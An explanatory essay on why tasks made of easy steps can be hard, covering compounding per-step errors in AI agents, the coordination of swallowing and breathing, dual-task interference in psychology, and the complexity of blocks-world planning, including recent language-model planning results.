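# Why a task made of easy steps can still be hard

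## What it means for the parts to be easy and the whole to be hard

A healthy adult can easily drink and easily breathe, but nobody can do both at the same instant, because water and air have to pass through the same stretch of throat.

Many tasks are hard or impossible even though each of their parts is easy. Engineers run into this problem when they build a machine out of reliable components, and planning theorists run into it in puzzles where every move is trivial. It has recently come up in artificial intelligence too. Automated agents can do many of the individual steps in an office job or a programming project, but it isn't obvious how well that predicts whether they can do the whole job. The question is how often a performer will complete a composed task (one that succeeds only if all its subtasks succeed, together or in order), given how often it succeeds at each subtask alone, and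 what explains any difference.

### Easy at what rate?

The word "easy" is useful here only with a success rate and the conditions under which it was measured. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a company's rules. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that the success rate in one of the test's domains falls below 25% when a task counts as done only if the agent succeeds on all eight of eight attempts. An agent with a respectable-sounding 84% chance of success on each attempt would score about that low.

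The τ-bench figure is from 2024, but newer models show the same effect. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 recent models five attempts at each of 467 jobs that involve sending requests to online services. Every model solved at least 85% of the jobs at least once, but the share that a model solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. Whether these jobs are easy for the weakest model depends on whether it has to solve them once or every time.

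Performance measured in one setting may not carry over to another. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* also cites an average performance drop of 39% when instructions arrive over several turns of a conversation, because models commit to an answer early and then fail to recover.

### Where the extra difficulty comes from

A whole can be harder than its parts for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

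A small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps. A proofreader who overlooks one misprint in a hundred will do fine on a page but will almost certainly miss something in a book, because the book has more misprints to catch, even though each is no harder to spot.

Doing one part can also make another harder. Drinking while breathing is the extreme case, and driving while typing a message is a more familiar one. Testing each part alone will never reveal this interference.

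Putting easy steps in the right order can also be hard. Anyone can slide a tile in a sliding puzzle, but with three possible moves at each of twenty steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, and most of them don't help solve the puzzle.

Finally, joining the results is itself a step, and people often overlook it. Two programmers can each write a working half of a program, but the whole can still fail because one half uses metres and the other uses feet. Wan and colleagues found a similar problem in their longest jobs, which were chains of 20 subtasks. Excluding two groups of chains with jobs that no model ever passed, 77% of the failing runs had completed all the work that the grader checked but then delivered a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated settings, so 77% is not a general rate.

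### The multiplication rule

Only the multiplying of errors has a simple formula. Take a task with n necessary steps, each correct with probability p (the per-step accuracy). The chance that the first two steps both come out right is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given that the first went right. If the first has no bearing on the second, that is p times p. Carrying on to the last step gives

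P(all n steps correct) = p^n.

Reliability engineers multiply the success probabilities of components in series, where every one has to work. The same calculation applies to the steps of a task. At 95% accuracy per step, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time. At 99%, a hundred steps all succeed about 37% of the time.

It is often more useful to turn the formula round and ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives

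n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5 this comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

| Per-step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

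The lengths in the table are almost inversely proportional to the error rate e = 1 − p, because ln(p) is very close to −e when e is small. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the length reached about ten times longer. For rough estimates, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound of exp(−en) on the probability of success over n steps. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the exponent is −1 and the bound is about 37%.

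People draw opposite conclusions from this decay. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) argues that it prevents better models alone from giving businesses the reliability they need, and calls even a 90.5% success rate over 100 steps unacceptable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula but stress the gain. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but under the formula it multiplies the achievable task length by ten. Both papers have the arithmetic right. They differ because the first holds accuracy per step fixed while the task grows, and the second lets it rise.

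The required success rate matters about as much as the accuracy. Under the rule, the task length at 80% success is about a third of the length at 50%, whatever the per-step accuracy p. If a user needs 99% success from a performer with 99% per-step accuracy, the task can be only one step long. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* lists this sensitivity among the main reasons many tasks remain unautomated even though, on paper, they are short enough for current systems.

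What counts as a step is a choice, so accuracies are comparable only when the steps are about the same size. Ten steps at 99% each make one subtask at about 90%, so both figures can describe the same performance. The formula also gives the loss to expect when combining the parts causes no extra errors. Suppose a model solves each of ten parts 95% of the time, so that it gets all ten right separately about 60% of the time. If it also completes the composed task 60% of the time, the composition gap, which is the difference between those two figures, is zero, and combining the parts has not lowered its success rate. If it completed the composed task only 40% of the time, interference, ordering or joining would have to account for the 20-point gap.

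### What the rule assumes

The rule needs three things to be true: errors are independent of each other, every step is necessary, and nothing gets repaired.

If errors are independent, 99% accuracy per step gives about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. If they are not, the same average accuracy is compatible with success rates from 0 to 99%. The rate is 99% if one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, and 0 if every run has exactly one error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that holds whether or not errors are independent, which multiplies together the chance of completing each step given that all earlier steps succeeded. This formula is harder to use because each of those chances has to be measured.

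Real agents depart from the simple rule, sometimes by doing better than it predicts. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on the single subtasks that Wan and colleagues set, which implies about 35% for a chain of 20, but it achieved 72.7%. Correlated successes probably explain some of the difference. Some of it also arises because the grader did not check every intermediate subtask, so a run could get a few wrong and still pass.

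Counting the steps can mislead too. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps failing and retrying may turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. Anyone who takes n from the log will then put 80 into the formula instead of 20. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding "a useful null model" in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks. That seems about right, because it is useful as a baseline for comparing results but poor as a forecast.

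### What repair does

Suppose an agent catches nine in ten of its errors and fixes them before they do any damage, without introducing new ones. It still gets one step in a hundred wrong on the first try, but only one in a thousand stays wrong. Its effective accuracy per step is now 99.9%, which raises its success rate on a hundred-step task from 37% to about 90%.

An error usually lingers for a while before it either does damage or gets fixed. Wang and colleagues model this by treating a run as clean, contaminated (it contains an error that is still reversible) or permanently failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing at each step. Without recovery, about one run in ten is still going after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten are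 still going. They chose these numbers for illustration, so the size of the effect means little, but survival over long runs in such a model depends mainly on the recovery rate.

The same researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study cannot show how often agents recover, because a sample of only failures leaves out every run in which an agent noticed its mistake and corrected it. But it does suggest that the information needed to correct an error is often available but unused.

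Losing less work when something goes wrong can make a long task easier, even without catching more errors. Herbert Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers, in a passage that Hapgood's *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) quotes. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and each time a watchmaker adds a part there is a 1% chance of an interruption. Tempus builds the watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he has to put it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. Tempus completes a whole watch undisturbed about four times in 100,000 attempts, while Hora completes a subassembly about 90% of the time. Simon reckoned that Tempus would need some 4,000 times as long per watch. According to a set of reading questions from MIT, Nancy Lynch noticed that this is off by a factor of two, and a direct calculation gives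 roughly 2,000.

Software developers get Hora's advantage by saving a working state and returning to it after a failure. But this doesn't help if the saved state already contains the fault. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or a policy, and the restored agent would have followed it again.

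### Agents, planning and execution

A language model by itself only produces text. It takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and continues it in small pieces called tokens. To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model the user's request along with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies with a final message. Because a model can take in only so many tokens at once, Codex replaces the record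 of a long session with a shorter version when it grows past a threshold.

The result of each step becomes part of the input to the next, so there is little reason to expect errors to be independent. A mistake stays in the context, where later steps can build on it. But tool results bring in facts from outside the model, which give it a chance to correct the mistake. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* warns developers about compounding errors and says it is crucial for an agent to get "ground truth" from its environment at each step.

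The same loop mixes planning, which is finding which steps to take and in what order, with execution, which is carrying out steps whose order is already known. Suppose an agent fails to book a journey with ten connections. It may never have found a sequence of trains that fits together, or it may have found one and then typed the wrong date into the seventh booking. The multiplication rule is relevant to the wrong date, and fewer slips or better checking would help. But if the agent never found a sequence that fits together, it would fail even if it made every booking flawlessly, although the rule with p = 1 predicts certain success.

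When a model fails a long task, the failure alone doesn't show whether it reasoned badly or made a mistake carrying out a correct plan. Some critics concluded that models cannot reason because they failed on long, simple puzzles. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models had followed the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake, which looks more like a failure of execution. To test execution alone, they gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, and errors still accumulated as the task grew longer.

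Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell a bad plan from a badly executed step. Chen and colleagues describe how plans made in advance routinely violate constraints that an agent discovers only once it starts acting. Many agents therefore plan a step, take it, look at the result and plan again, and a bad plan and a badly executed step can then look much the same in the record of the run. The clearest way to tell them apart is still to supply a correct plan and see whether the failure persists, but this works only on tasks for which somebody already has a correct plan.

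## Drinking and breathing: easy acts that compete for the same body

Nobody has to plan how to drink a glass of water, even though water and air both pass through the throat and the water can enter the windpipe.

### How a swallow interrupts a breath

*Coordination of Respiration, Swallowing, and Chewing in Healthy Young Adults* (Hao, Sasa and colleagues, 2021) describes the movements of a swallow. The tongue pushes the water backwards. Muscles lift the larynx, at the top of the windpipe, and it closes. The throat squeezes the water down, and a ring of muscle at the top of the gullet relaxes to let it in. No air can pass while the larynx is closed, so breathing stops until it reopens. Networks of nerve cells in the lower brainstem control swallowing and breathing, and probably exchange signals.

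The pause in breathing during a swallow is short. In *Inappropriate Timing of Swallow in the Respiratory Cycle Causes Breathing–Swallowing Discoordination*, Yagi, Oku and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,648 small swallows of water or jelly and found that breathing stopped for an average of 0.93 seconds in healthy people, most of them elderly. *The pilot study examining the effects of swallowing position on lung volume* gives a shorter average pause for people sitting up (0.78 seconds) than for people lying on their side (1.17 seconds).

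In 84% of the healthy swallows that Yagi and colleagues recorded, the person was breathing out both before and after the pause. This is the safest time to swallow. *Respiratory–Swallow Training in Head and Neck Cancer* explains that during an out-breath the larynx already sits high and the vocal folds lie close to the midline, which makes it easier to close the airway in time. Starting the swallow on an out-breath also helps build pressure below the vocal folds, which keeps liquid out of the airway.

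Drinking a whole glass takes many swallows, and the drinker has to breathe between some of them. Hao and colleagues asked 21 healthy young adults to drink 100 ml of water without taking a breath. It took about nine swallows and 10.7 seconds, and five of the 21 could not do it. At that pace, a 250 ml glass would take about 27 seconds without air. People drink a glass comfortably because they alternate between swallowing and breathing. The task therefore requires skill in timing, which neither a test of breathing at rest nor a test of how strongly the throat squeezes would measure.

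### When the timing fails

Babies born at full term fit their breaths into bursts of sucking, but premature babies often can't do this yet. According to *A New Bottle Design Decreases Hypoxemic Episodes during Feeding in Preterm Infants*, premature babies whose blood oxygen is normal in ordinary air can see it fall significantly during bottle-feeding. The review *Oral Feeding Competences of Healthy Preterm Infants* found that babies coordinate swallowing and breathing significantly differently before and after 34 weeks from the mother's last period. Even at 36 weeks, premature babies' breathing during feeds is not fully mature.

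*Differences in the swallowing process of newborns and healthy preterm infants* also mentions these babies' weak muscles and early fatigue, so a failed feed doesn't prove that coordination was at fault. Some of the difficulty comes from the bottle. With the redesigned bottle, babies drank 6.9 ml a minute instead of 5.0 and kept their oxygen levels up better.

A stroke can disrupt swallowing in adults who have done it safely all their lives. *The Relationship Between Dysphagia and Pneumonia in Acute Stroke Patients* reports that 30 to 65% of stroke patients have trouble swallowing and about 14% get pneumonia. Those figures don't separate bad timing from weak muscles, but Yagi and colleagues recorded the timing of breathing and swallowing in 30 patients with swallowing trouble, many of whom had had a stroke. These patients breathed in straight after 19% of their swallows, compared with 7% for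 healthy people of about the same age. Breathing in at that moment can draw whatever is left in the throat into the lungs.

The patients also took longer to start swallowing once their breathing had stopped (0.41 seconds, compared with 0.27). Yagi and colleagues think this delay pushes some swallows too late in the breathing cycle. Across everyone they recorded, an in-breath followed 14% of late swallows but 6% of mid-cycle swallows. The patients contributed just 105 swallows, so the exact rates are uncertain.

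### Choosing two responses at once

Drinking and breathing interfere with each other because both use the throat. More surprisingly, two simple tasks can also interfere when one uses the ears and voice and the other uses the eyes and a hand.

In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says a word that depends on its pitch. A moment later a shape appears, and the person presses a key that depends on the shape. Either response alone usually takes less than a second. But when the shape appears very soon after the tone, the keypress is delayed, by several hundred milliseconds according to *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

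*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed four decades of research on the delay. The delay appears whether people respond with their hands, feet, eyes or voice, so competition for the same fingers can't explain it. It also nearly vanishes when the earlier signal needs no response, so just noticing that signal doesn't cause the delay.

Pashler's explanation is that people can choose only one response at a time. He compares this to a bank with a single teller. A customer can fill in a deposit slip while the teller serves someone else, but then has to wait for the window. To put the model into a formula, let a be the time needed to perceive a signal, b the time to choose a response, c the time to produce it, and g the gap between the two signals. The reaction time to the later signal is

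RT₂ = max(a₁ + b₁ − g, a₂) + b₂ + c₂,

where 1 marks the earlier signal and 2 the later one. The later choice can begin only when the earlier choice is over and the person has perceived the later signal, so the formula takes whichever of those moments comes last.

Suppose each task, done alone, takes 350 milliseconds: 100 to perceive the signal, 150 to choose a response and 100 to produce it. If both signals arrive at once, one of the responses takes 500 milliseconds. If the second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, the later response takes 450, and with a gap of 150 or more there is no delay.

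The formula doesn't contain c₁, so it predicts that a response that takes longer to produce will not delay the next one. In one experiment, people answered the earlier signal with three keypresses instead of one. This took about 489 milliseconds longer, but delayed their spoken answer to the later signal by only 64 milliseconds. The formula also predicts that a faint later signal, which takes longer to perceive, will add less delay when the gap between signals is short, because the person would have been waiting anyway. Several experiments confirm this. Making the later choice harder should add the same delay whatever the gap. Shuffling which key went with which shape added about 60 milliseconds at both short and long gaps.

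The 64 milliseconds should have been zero, so the model isn't complete. Pashler suggests that people occasionally have to correct the earlier response, which occupies the bottleneck again.

Alternatively, both choices may go on at once but share a limited mental capacity, which slows each of them down. Pashler tested this by asking people to give equal weight to two tasks whose signals sometimes coincided. If people could share capacity, some should have produced two moderately slow responses. Most people clearly finished one choice before the other, and the rest gave both responses as a pair. He acknowledged that a single study can't rule out sharing, and more recent studies still support it in some situations. In *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding*, people who chose keypresses while memorising what they heard remembered less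 and reacted more slowly, which a shared capacity would explain.

Or perhaps people can make both choices at once but decide not to. They are usually told to answer the earlier signal first, and the safest way to comply is to hold back the other response. Meyer and Kieras developed this idea in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997). Their computer models can apply the rules for two tasks at the same time yet still reproduce the delay. If this account is right, practice and different instructions should be able to remove the delay.

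### What practice removes

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, tried to remove it. Students said "one", "two" or "three" depending on the pitch of a tone, and pressed one of three keys depending on the position of a letter O on a screen. The tone and the letter came at the same moment, neither task had priority, and the students earned bonuses for speed. The table gives the average reaction times, in milliseconds, of the seven students whose results the researchers analysed.

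| Task | Session 2, alone | Session 2, together | Session 5, alone | Session 5, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and spoken number | 604 | 725 | 445 | 456 |
| Letter position and keypress | 306 | 352 | 279 | 283 |

By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials of each task, doing both at once slowed the spoken answers by 11 milliseconds and the keypresses by 4. Neither delay was statistically distinguishable from zero. The students still got more spoken answers wrong when they did both tasks (5.4%) than when they did only the spoken one (3.1%).

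Schumacher and colleagues anticipated the objection that the bottleneck might still exist, but that the two tasks did not need it at the same time. When the signals arrive together, the formula gives no delay as long as a₁ + b₁ is no greater than a₂. The keypress task was very quick, so perhaps the students had chosen a key before they were ready to choose a number.

The researchers ran two more experiments to answer this. In one, the same students followed the usual procedure, with the tone first and priority for the spoken answer, and their keypresses became slow again. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the slowing to the instructions. But a bottleneck would also slow the keypresses, because the quick task now had to wait for the slow one, so the result fits both explanations.

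The remaining experiment is stronger evidence. Eleven new students used a shuffled arrangement of keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. In the sixth session, five of them slowed by only about 14 milliseconds on average when they combined the tasks. Four others still slowed by about 170 milliseconds. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that those four preferred a cautious strategy, but they did not observe strategies directly.

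Later studies reached conflicting conclusions. Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry (2002), in *Simultaneous dual-task performance reveals parallel response selection after practice*, concluded that the two tasks no longer shared a bottleneck after practice. They had added a short interval between the signals, which should have changed the reaction times if one task had been waiting for the other. According to the University of Iowa's *Dual-task Inference*, the interval changed only the time between the two responses. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) argues that flaws in the earlier experiments had hidden some of the interference. Its two experiments reduced those flaws and showed a statistically significant loss in performance.

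The dispute continues. Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach had people practise for up to twelve days, judging the size of a circle with one hand while naming the pitch of a sound. They got faster and made fewer errors, but Leonhardt (2026) reports in *Psychology*, a University of Halle press release, that even very small changes to the tasks made them slower and less accurate again. The researchers conclude that practice teaches people to order the mental steps so that they no longer collide, but doesn't remove the bottleneck. This is plausible, but people who had learned to make both choices in parallel might also slow down when the tasks changed.

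The benefit of practice seems to be tied to the combination of tasks that people practised. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* reports that multitasking impaired performance again when people who had prepared for two tasks had to do three. In *Transferability of Dual-Task Coordination Skills after Practice with Changing Component Tasks*, people who had also practised the tasks together did better on the combination than people who had only practised them separately, entirely because they responded faster in the slower, auditory task. This suggests that they had learned something about coordinating the tasks, as well as getting better at each one.

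Age limits how much practice can help. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* reviews an experiment in which adults in their twenties and adults aged 57 to 68 both improved over eight sessions. By the end, the younger group's remaining loss from doing two tasks at once was 14% as large as the older group's.

### People who stop walking when they talk

Some older people find it hard even to walk and talk at the same time. In 1997, Lundin-Olsson and colleagues observed 58 residents of care institutions, whose average age was 80, and noted who stopped walking when a conversation began. *Transforming a Concept in a Tool* describes a common version of the test, in which an examiner walks with the person and asks a question, such as one about medication.

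Of the 12 residents who stopped walking when they talked, 10 fell within six months, compared with 11 of the 46 who kept walking. These counts are calculated from the percentages in Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Stops walking when talking*. Stopping was a strong warning sign, but the test missed about half of the people who fell.

The usual explanation is that walking demands more attention as people age (Young, Olonilua and colleagues, 2015, *Examining links between anxiety, reinvestment and walking when talking by older adults*). Someone who stops walking to answer goes back to doing the two things in turn, much as a drinker alternates between swallowing and breathing. This is a sensible response to interference and usually adds only a little time. The test predicts falls, but it doesn't show that talking causes them, since stopping may be a sign of poor balance or general frailty.

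Results since then have been mixed. *Dual tasking as a predictor of falls in post-stroke*, published in 2025, reports a higher risk of falls after a stroke among people who stop walking when they talk. In a small study of Parkinson's disease, the test identified only 14% of the patients who fell. The test also flags few fitter people. In *Functional reserve mitigates cognitive-motor dual-task costs in older adults*, which covers 4,443 people aged 60 and over, only about 3% of those with a recorded answer stopped walking when they talked.

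*Walking and talking as predictors of falls* (2003), a study of very old people in the general population, is the most direct challenge. It found that a test of walking while doing a verbal task predicted falls no better than a test of walking only. Slow walkers were more likely to fall, so the simpler test was enough to reveal much of the risk in this group.

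## Stacking blocks: simple moves whose order is hard to find

A drinker avoids trouble by alternating between swallowing and breathing. Doing one thing at a time isn't always enough when stacking toy blocks, because a move that finishes one part of the job can get in the way of another.

Planning researchers have studied this difficulty since the 1960s in the blocks world, which consists of some cubes and a table big enough to hold them all. Each block sits on the table or on one other block. The only action is to pick up a block with nothing on top of it and put it on the table or on another uncovered block. A problem specifies the starting arrangement and what should be true at the end, and a plan is a sequence of moves that gets from one to the other.

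### The Sussman anomaly

The most famous blocks problem has only three blocks. Allen Brown proposed it, but it is named after Gerald Sussman, who made it widely known in the 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and A and B sit on the table. The goals are to have A on B and B on C.

Gupta and Nau (1992) show in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that the obvious approach of achieving one goal and then the other fails in either order.

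Suppose the planner works first on the goal of getting A onto B. It achieves this by moving C to the table and A onto B. B still has to go onto C, but A is now on top of B. The planner has to take A off again, which undoes the first goal, then move B onto C and put A back, for a total of five moves.

Suppose the planner starts by putting B on C instead. This takes one move, but A is now at the bottom of the pile, under C and B. To free A, the planner has to take B off C, which undoes the finished goal, and move C to the table. If it then puts A on B before doing anything else, B is still on the table, as before. Completing the tower from there brings the total to seven moves.

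The best plan has three moves:

1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

No plan can be shorter, because each of the three blocks has to move at least once. The first move makes it possible to put A on B, but the planner has to put B on C before doing so. On its own, putting A on B takes two moves, and putting B on C takes one. The whole tower takes the same total, so only the order of the moves makes it harder.

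### Subgoals that stay finished

Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if a solver can achieve them in some order without having to undo a finished one. The two goals of the Sussman anomaly are not serializable. The goal "B on C" is met whether B is put on C while C is still on A or after C has moved to the table, but only the second way leaves A free to go on top of B.

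Korf points out that one extra subgoal fixes this. If the list also includes having the bottom block on the table, the planner can put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, without having to move any of them again. The same subgoal works for every tower, so the clash came from how people had divided up the task.

Other tasks, such as Rubik's Cube, are harder. The natural subgoals are to get each piece into its proper place, but every published solution that Korf knew of moves pieces that are already in place. It is also hard to tell whether a twist has helped. Korf computed how far each of the 3,674,160 arrangements of the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube is from being solved, and compared these distances with four simple measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right place. The average arrangement is 8.76 moves from the solution, and this average hardly changed with the score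 on any of the measures. The arrangements that looked closest to finished were further away than average.

As Korf acknowledges, any solvable puzzle meets the definition, because it has serializable subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the solution". But somebody would have to solve the puzzle to know when they had achieved one, so the definition is useful only when the solver can recognise with little work that a subgoal is finished.

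Korf's program for the cube searches for fixed sequences of twists, which he called macros. A macro may disturb finished pieces along the way, but by the end it puts them back and gets one more piece into place. The program finds all the macros it needs in one search, which takes about as long as solving a single scrambled cube without them. After that, it can solve any scrambled cube by looking up one macro per subgoal. The solutions are longer than necessary, but the program does the hard search only once.

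Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, found that many standard planning tests are also easier in parts than as a whole. When the goal is a single condition, such as getting one package to one city, a simple search provably solves these problems quickly. The full tests require several conditions at once, so Lipovetzky and Geffner also use the search to put the subgoals in order.

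### Any plan or the shortest plan

Blocks problems always have an easy solution, which is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so m blocks take at most 2m moves.

Unstacking and rebuilding everything can still be wasteful. If ten blocks stand in a tower and only the top one needs to move, to the table, the shortest plan has one move, but this method takes 17. Gupta and Nau's procedure leaves a block alone if it and everything beneath it are already where they should be. If q blocks can be left alone, each of the other m − q has to move at least once, and the procedure moves each of them at most twice. Its plans are therefore at most twice as long as the shortest one.

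Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Gupta and Nau prove that it is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a proof that is fast to check. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

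Gupta and Nau's simple procedure solves the Sussman anomaly in three moves by moving C straight to its final place on the table, then B straight onto C, and then A onto B. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks rather than from clashes like this one. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and A and B need to swap places. Neither can go straight to its destination, so one of them has to wait on the table, and the plan takes three moves instead of two.

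With one deadlock, it doesn't matter which block waits, but when many deadlocks overlap, the choice affects the length of the plan. The shortest plan has m − q + r moves, where r is the smallest number of blocks that have to wait on the table, and finding that smallest set is the hard part. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, putting block J on the table makes the plan longer, even though J is in three deadlocks and looks like the best block to set aside. Three other blocks have to go to the table anyway, and moving them also clears J's deadlocks. Every plan that puts J on the table needs at least 16 moves, while the shortest plan needs 15.

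Experts could not tell by intuition how hard this problem was. Before Gupta and Nau had a proof, they asked several prominent planning researchers about finding the shortest plan when the goal specifies every block's position. Some thought it was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously difficult.

### Why easy steps say so little

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies planning in general. In its model, a situation is a list of conditions that are either true or false. Each action requires some conditions to hold and makes some conditions true or false. For example, moving C from A to the table requires that C is on A and uncovered. Afterwards, C is on the table and A is uncovered.

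Bylander proves that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each action requires only two conditions and changes only two. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory no greater than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and computer scientists generally assume that they are harder than the hardest problems in NP.

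The proof disguises a computer as a planning problem. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one symbol on a tape, replaces it, moves one place along and enters a new internal state. Suppose that a machine in state q at position i should replace the symbol x with y, move right and enter state q′. Bylander turns this into three actions:

1. If the machine is in state q at position i and the symbol there is x, record that this change is under way and delete the record of state q.
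2. If the change is under way and the symbol is x, replace x with y.
3. If the change is under way and the symbol is y, put the machine in state q′ at position i + 1 and record that the change is over.

The goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine would accept it. A fast method for every planning problem would therefore quickly solve any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

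Every computation, whether it adds two numbers or breaks a cipher, is a sequence of operations about as simple as these three. Easy and hard problems both consist of easy steps, so we can't tell from the ease of the steps alone how hard it is to find the right sequence.

However, in Bylander's construction, only one action is possible at almost every point. The task is hard because the plan can be very long. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible situations, or more than a billion for n = 30, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

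Another of his results isolates the difficulty of choosing. Here each action requires only one condition and changes only one, which it can make true but never false, so no plan needs more actions than there are conditions. The problem is still NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. It is like planning a dinner at which every dish must be either spicy or mild. Each guest makes up to three requests, such as mild soup or spicy rice, and is satisfied if the host grants at least one. It is easy to choose spicy or mild for a single dish and to check whether a finished menu satisfies everyone, but 30 dishes allow more than a billion menus, and no known method is fast for every set of requests.

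Researchers are still working out which kinds of planning are hard. Bylander could not determine exactly how hard planning is when each action requires one condition and makes one condition true or false. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

These proofs are about the worst case. They imply that no fast method is likely to solve every problem of a given kind, but most of the problems people meet could still be easy. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux offer a program that finds the shortest plan and "copes pretty well with up to about 150 blocks", even though the task is NP-hard. Bylander notes that NP-complete problems seem to be hard only in narrow ranges, and that most planning problems in his model have efficient solutions under certain assumptions about which problems come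 up.

He also argues that no intelligent creature has time for computations that take exponentially long, so people and robots must plan some other way. They can settle for a plan that is good enough, or use a method that suits the particular kind of problem. Both work in the blocks world, where a plan twice as long as the shortest is usually fine and building from the bottom up removes the need to search. Every move is also reversible, so a bad choice wastes time but never makes the goal unreachable.

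Small changes to a task can remove these advantages. Gupta and Nau show that the shortest plan can be exponentially long if the blocks differ in size and the table has room for only a few piles, because the Tower of Hanoi is then a special case. A long plan is not necessarily hard to find, however, since the order of moves in the Tower of Hanoi is well known.

The general argument therefore shows only that being able to do each step doesn't guarantee being able to do the whole task. It gives no reason to think that a particular task is hard. A task's difficulty depends on whether someone already knows a good order, whether the planner can see its own progress, and whether it can undo its mistakes.

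### Language models on blocks problems

Several studies published in 2023 and 2024 concluded that language models could not plan. Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a set of planning tests whose blocks problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that the models of that time could not reliably solve the simplest planning tasks, even when prompted to reason step by step or trained further. Their performance collapsed almost completely when researchers replaced meaningful words such as "stack" with random strings.

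PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four of its datasets, including a disguised version of the blocks world. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help, but when it worked within a system built around PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, it scored 100% on three of the datasets and over 90% on the fourth.

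Corrêa and colleagues set much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many of 45 new blocks problems each system solved. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu are conventional planning programs. They had 30 minutes per problem, and the wording does not affect them.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
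|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 28 | 28 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |

Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with random names, probably by chance, since each model tried each problem only once. But the improvement since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is far too large to be chance. Across all eight kinds of planning problem in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 234.

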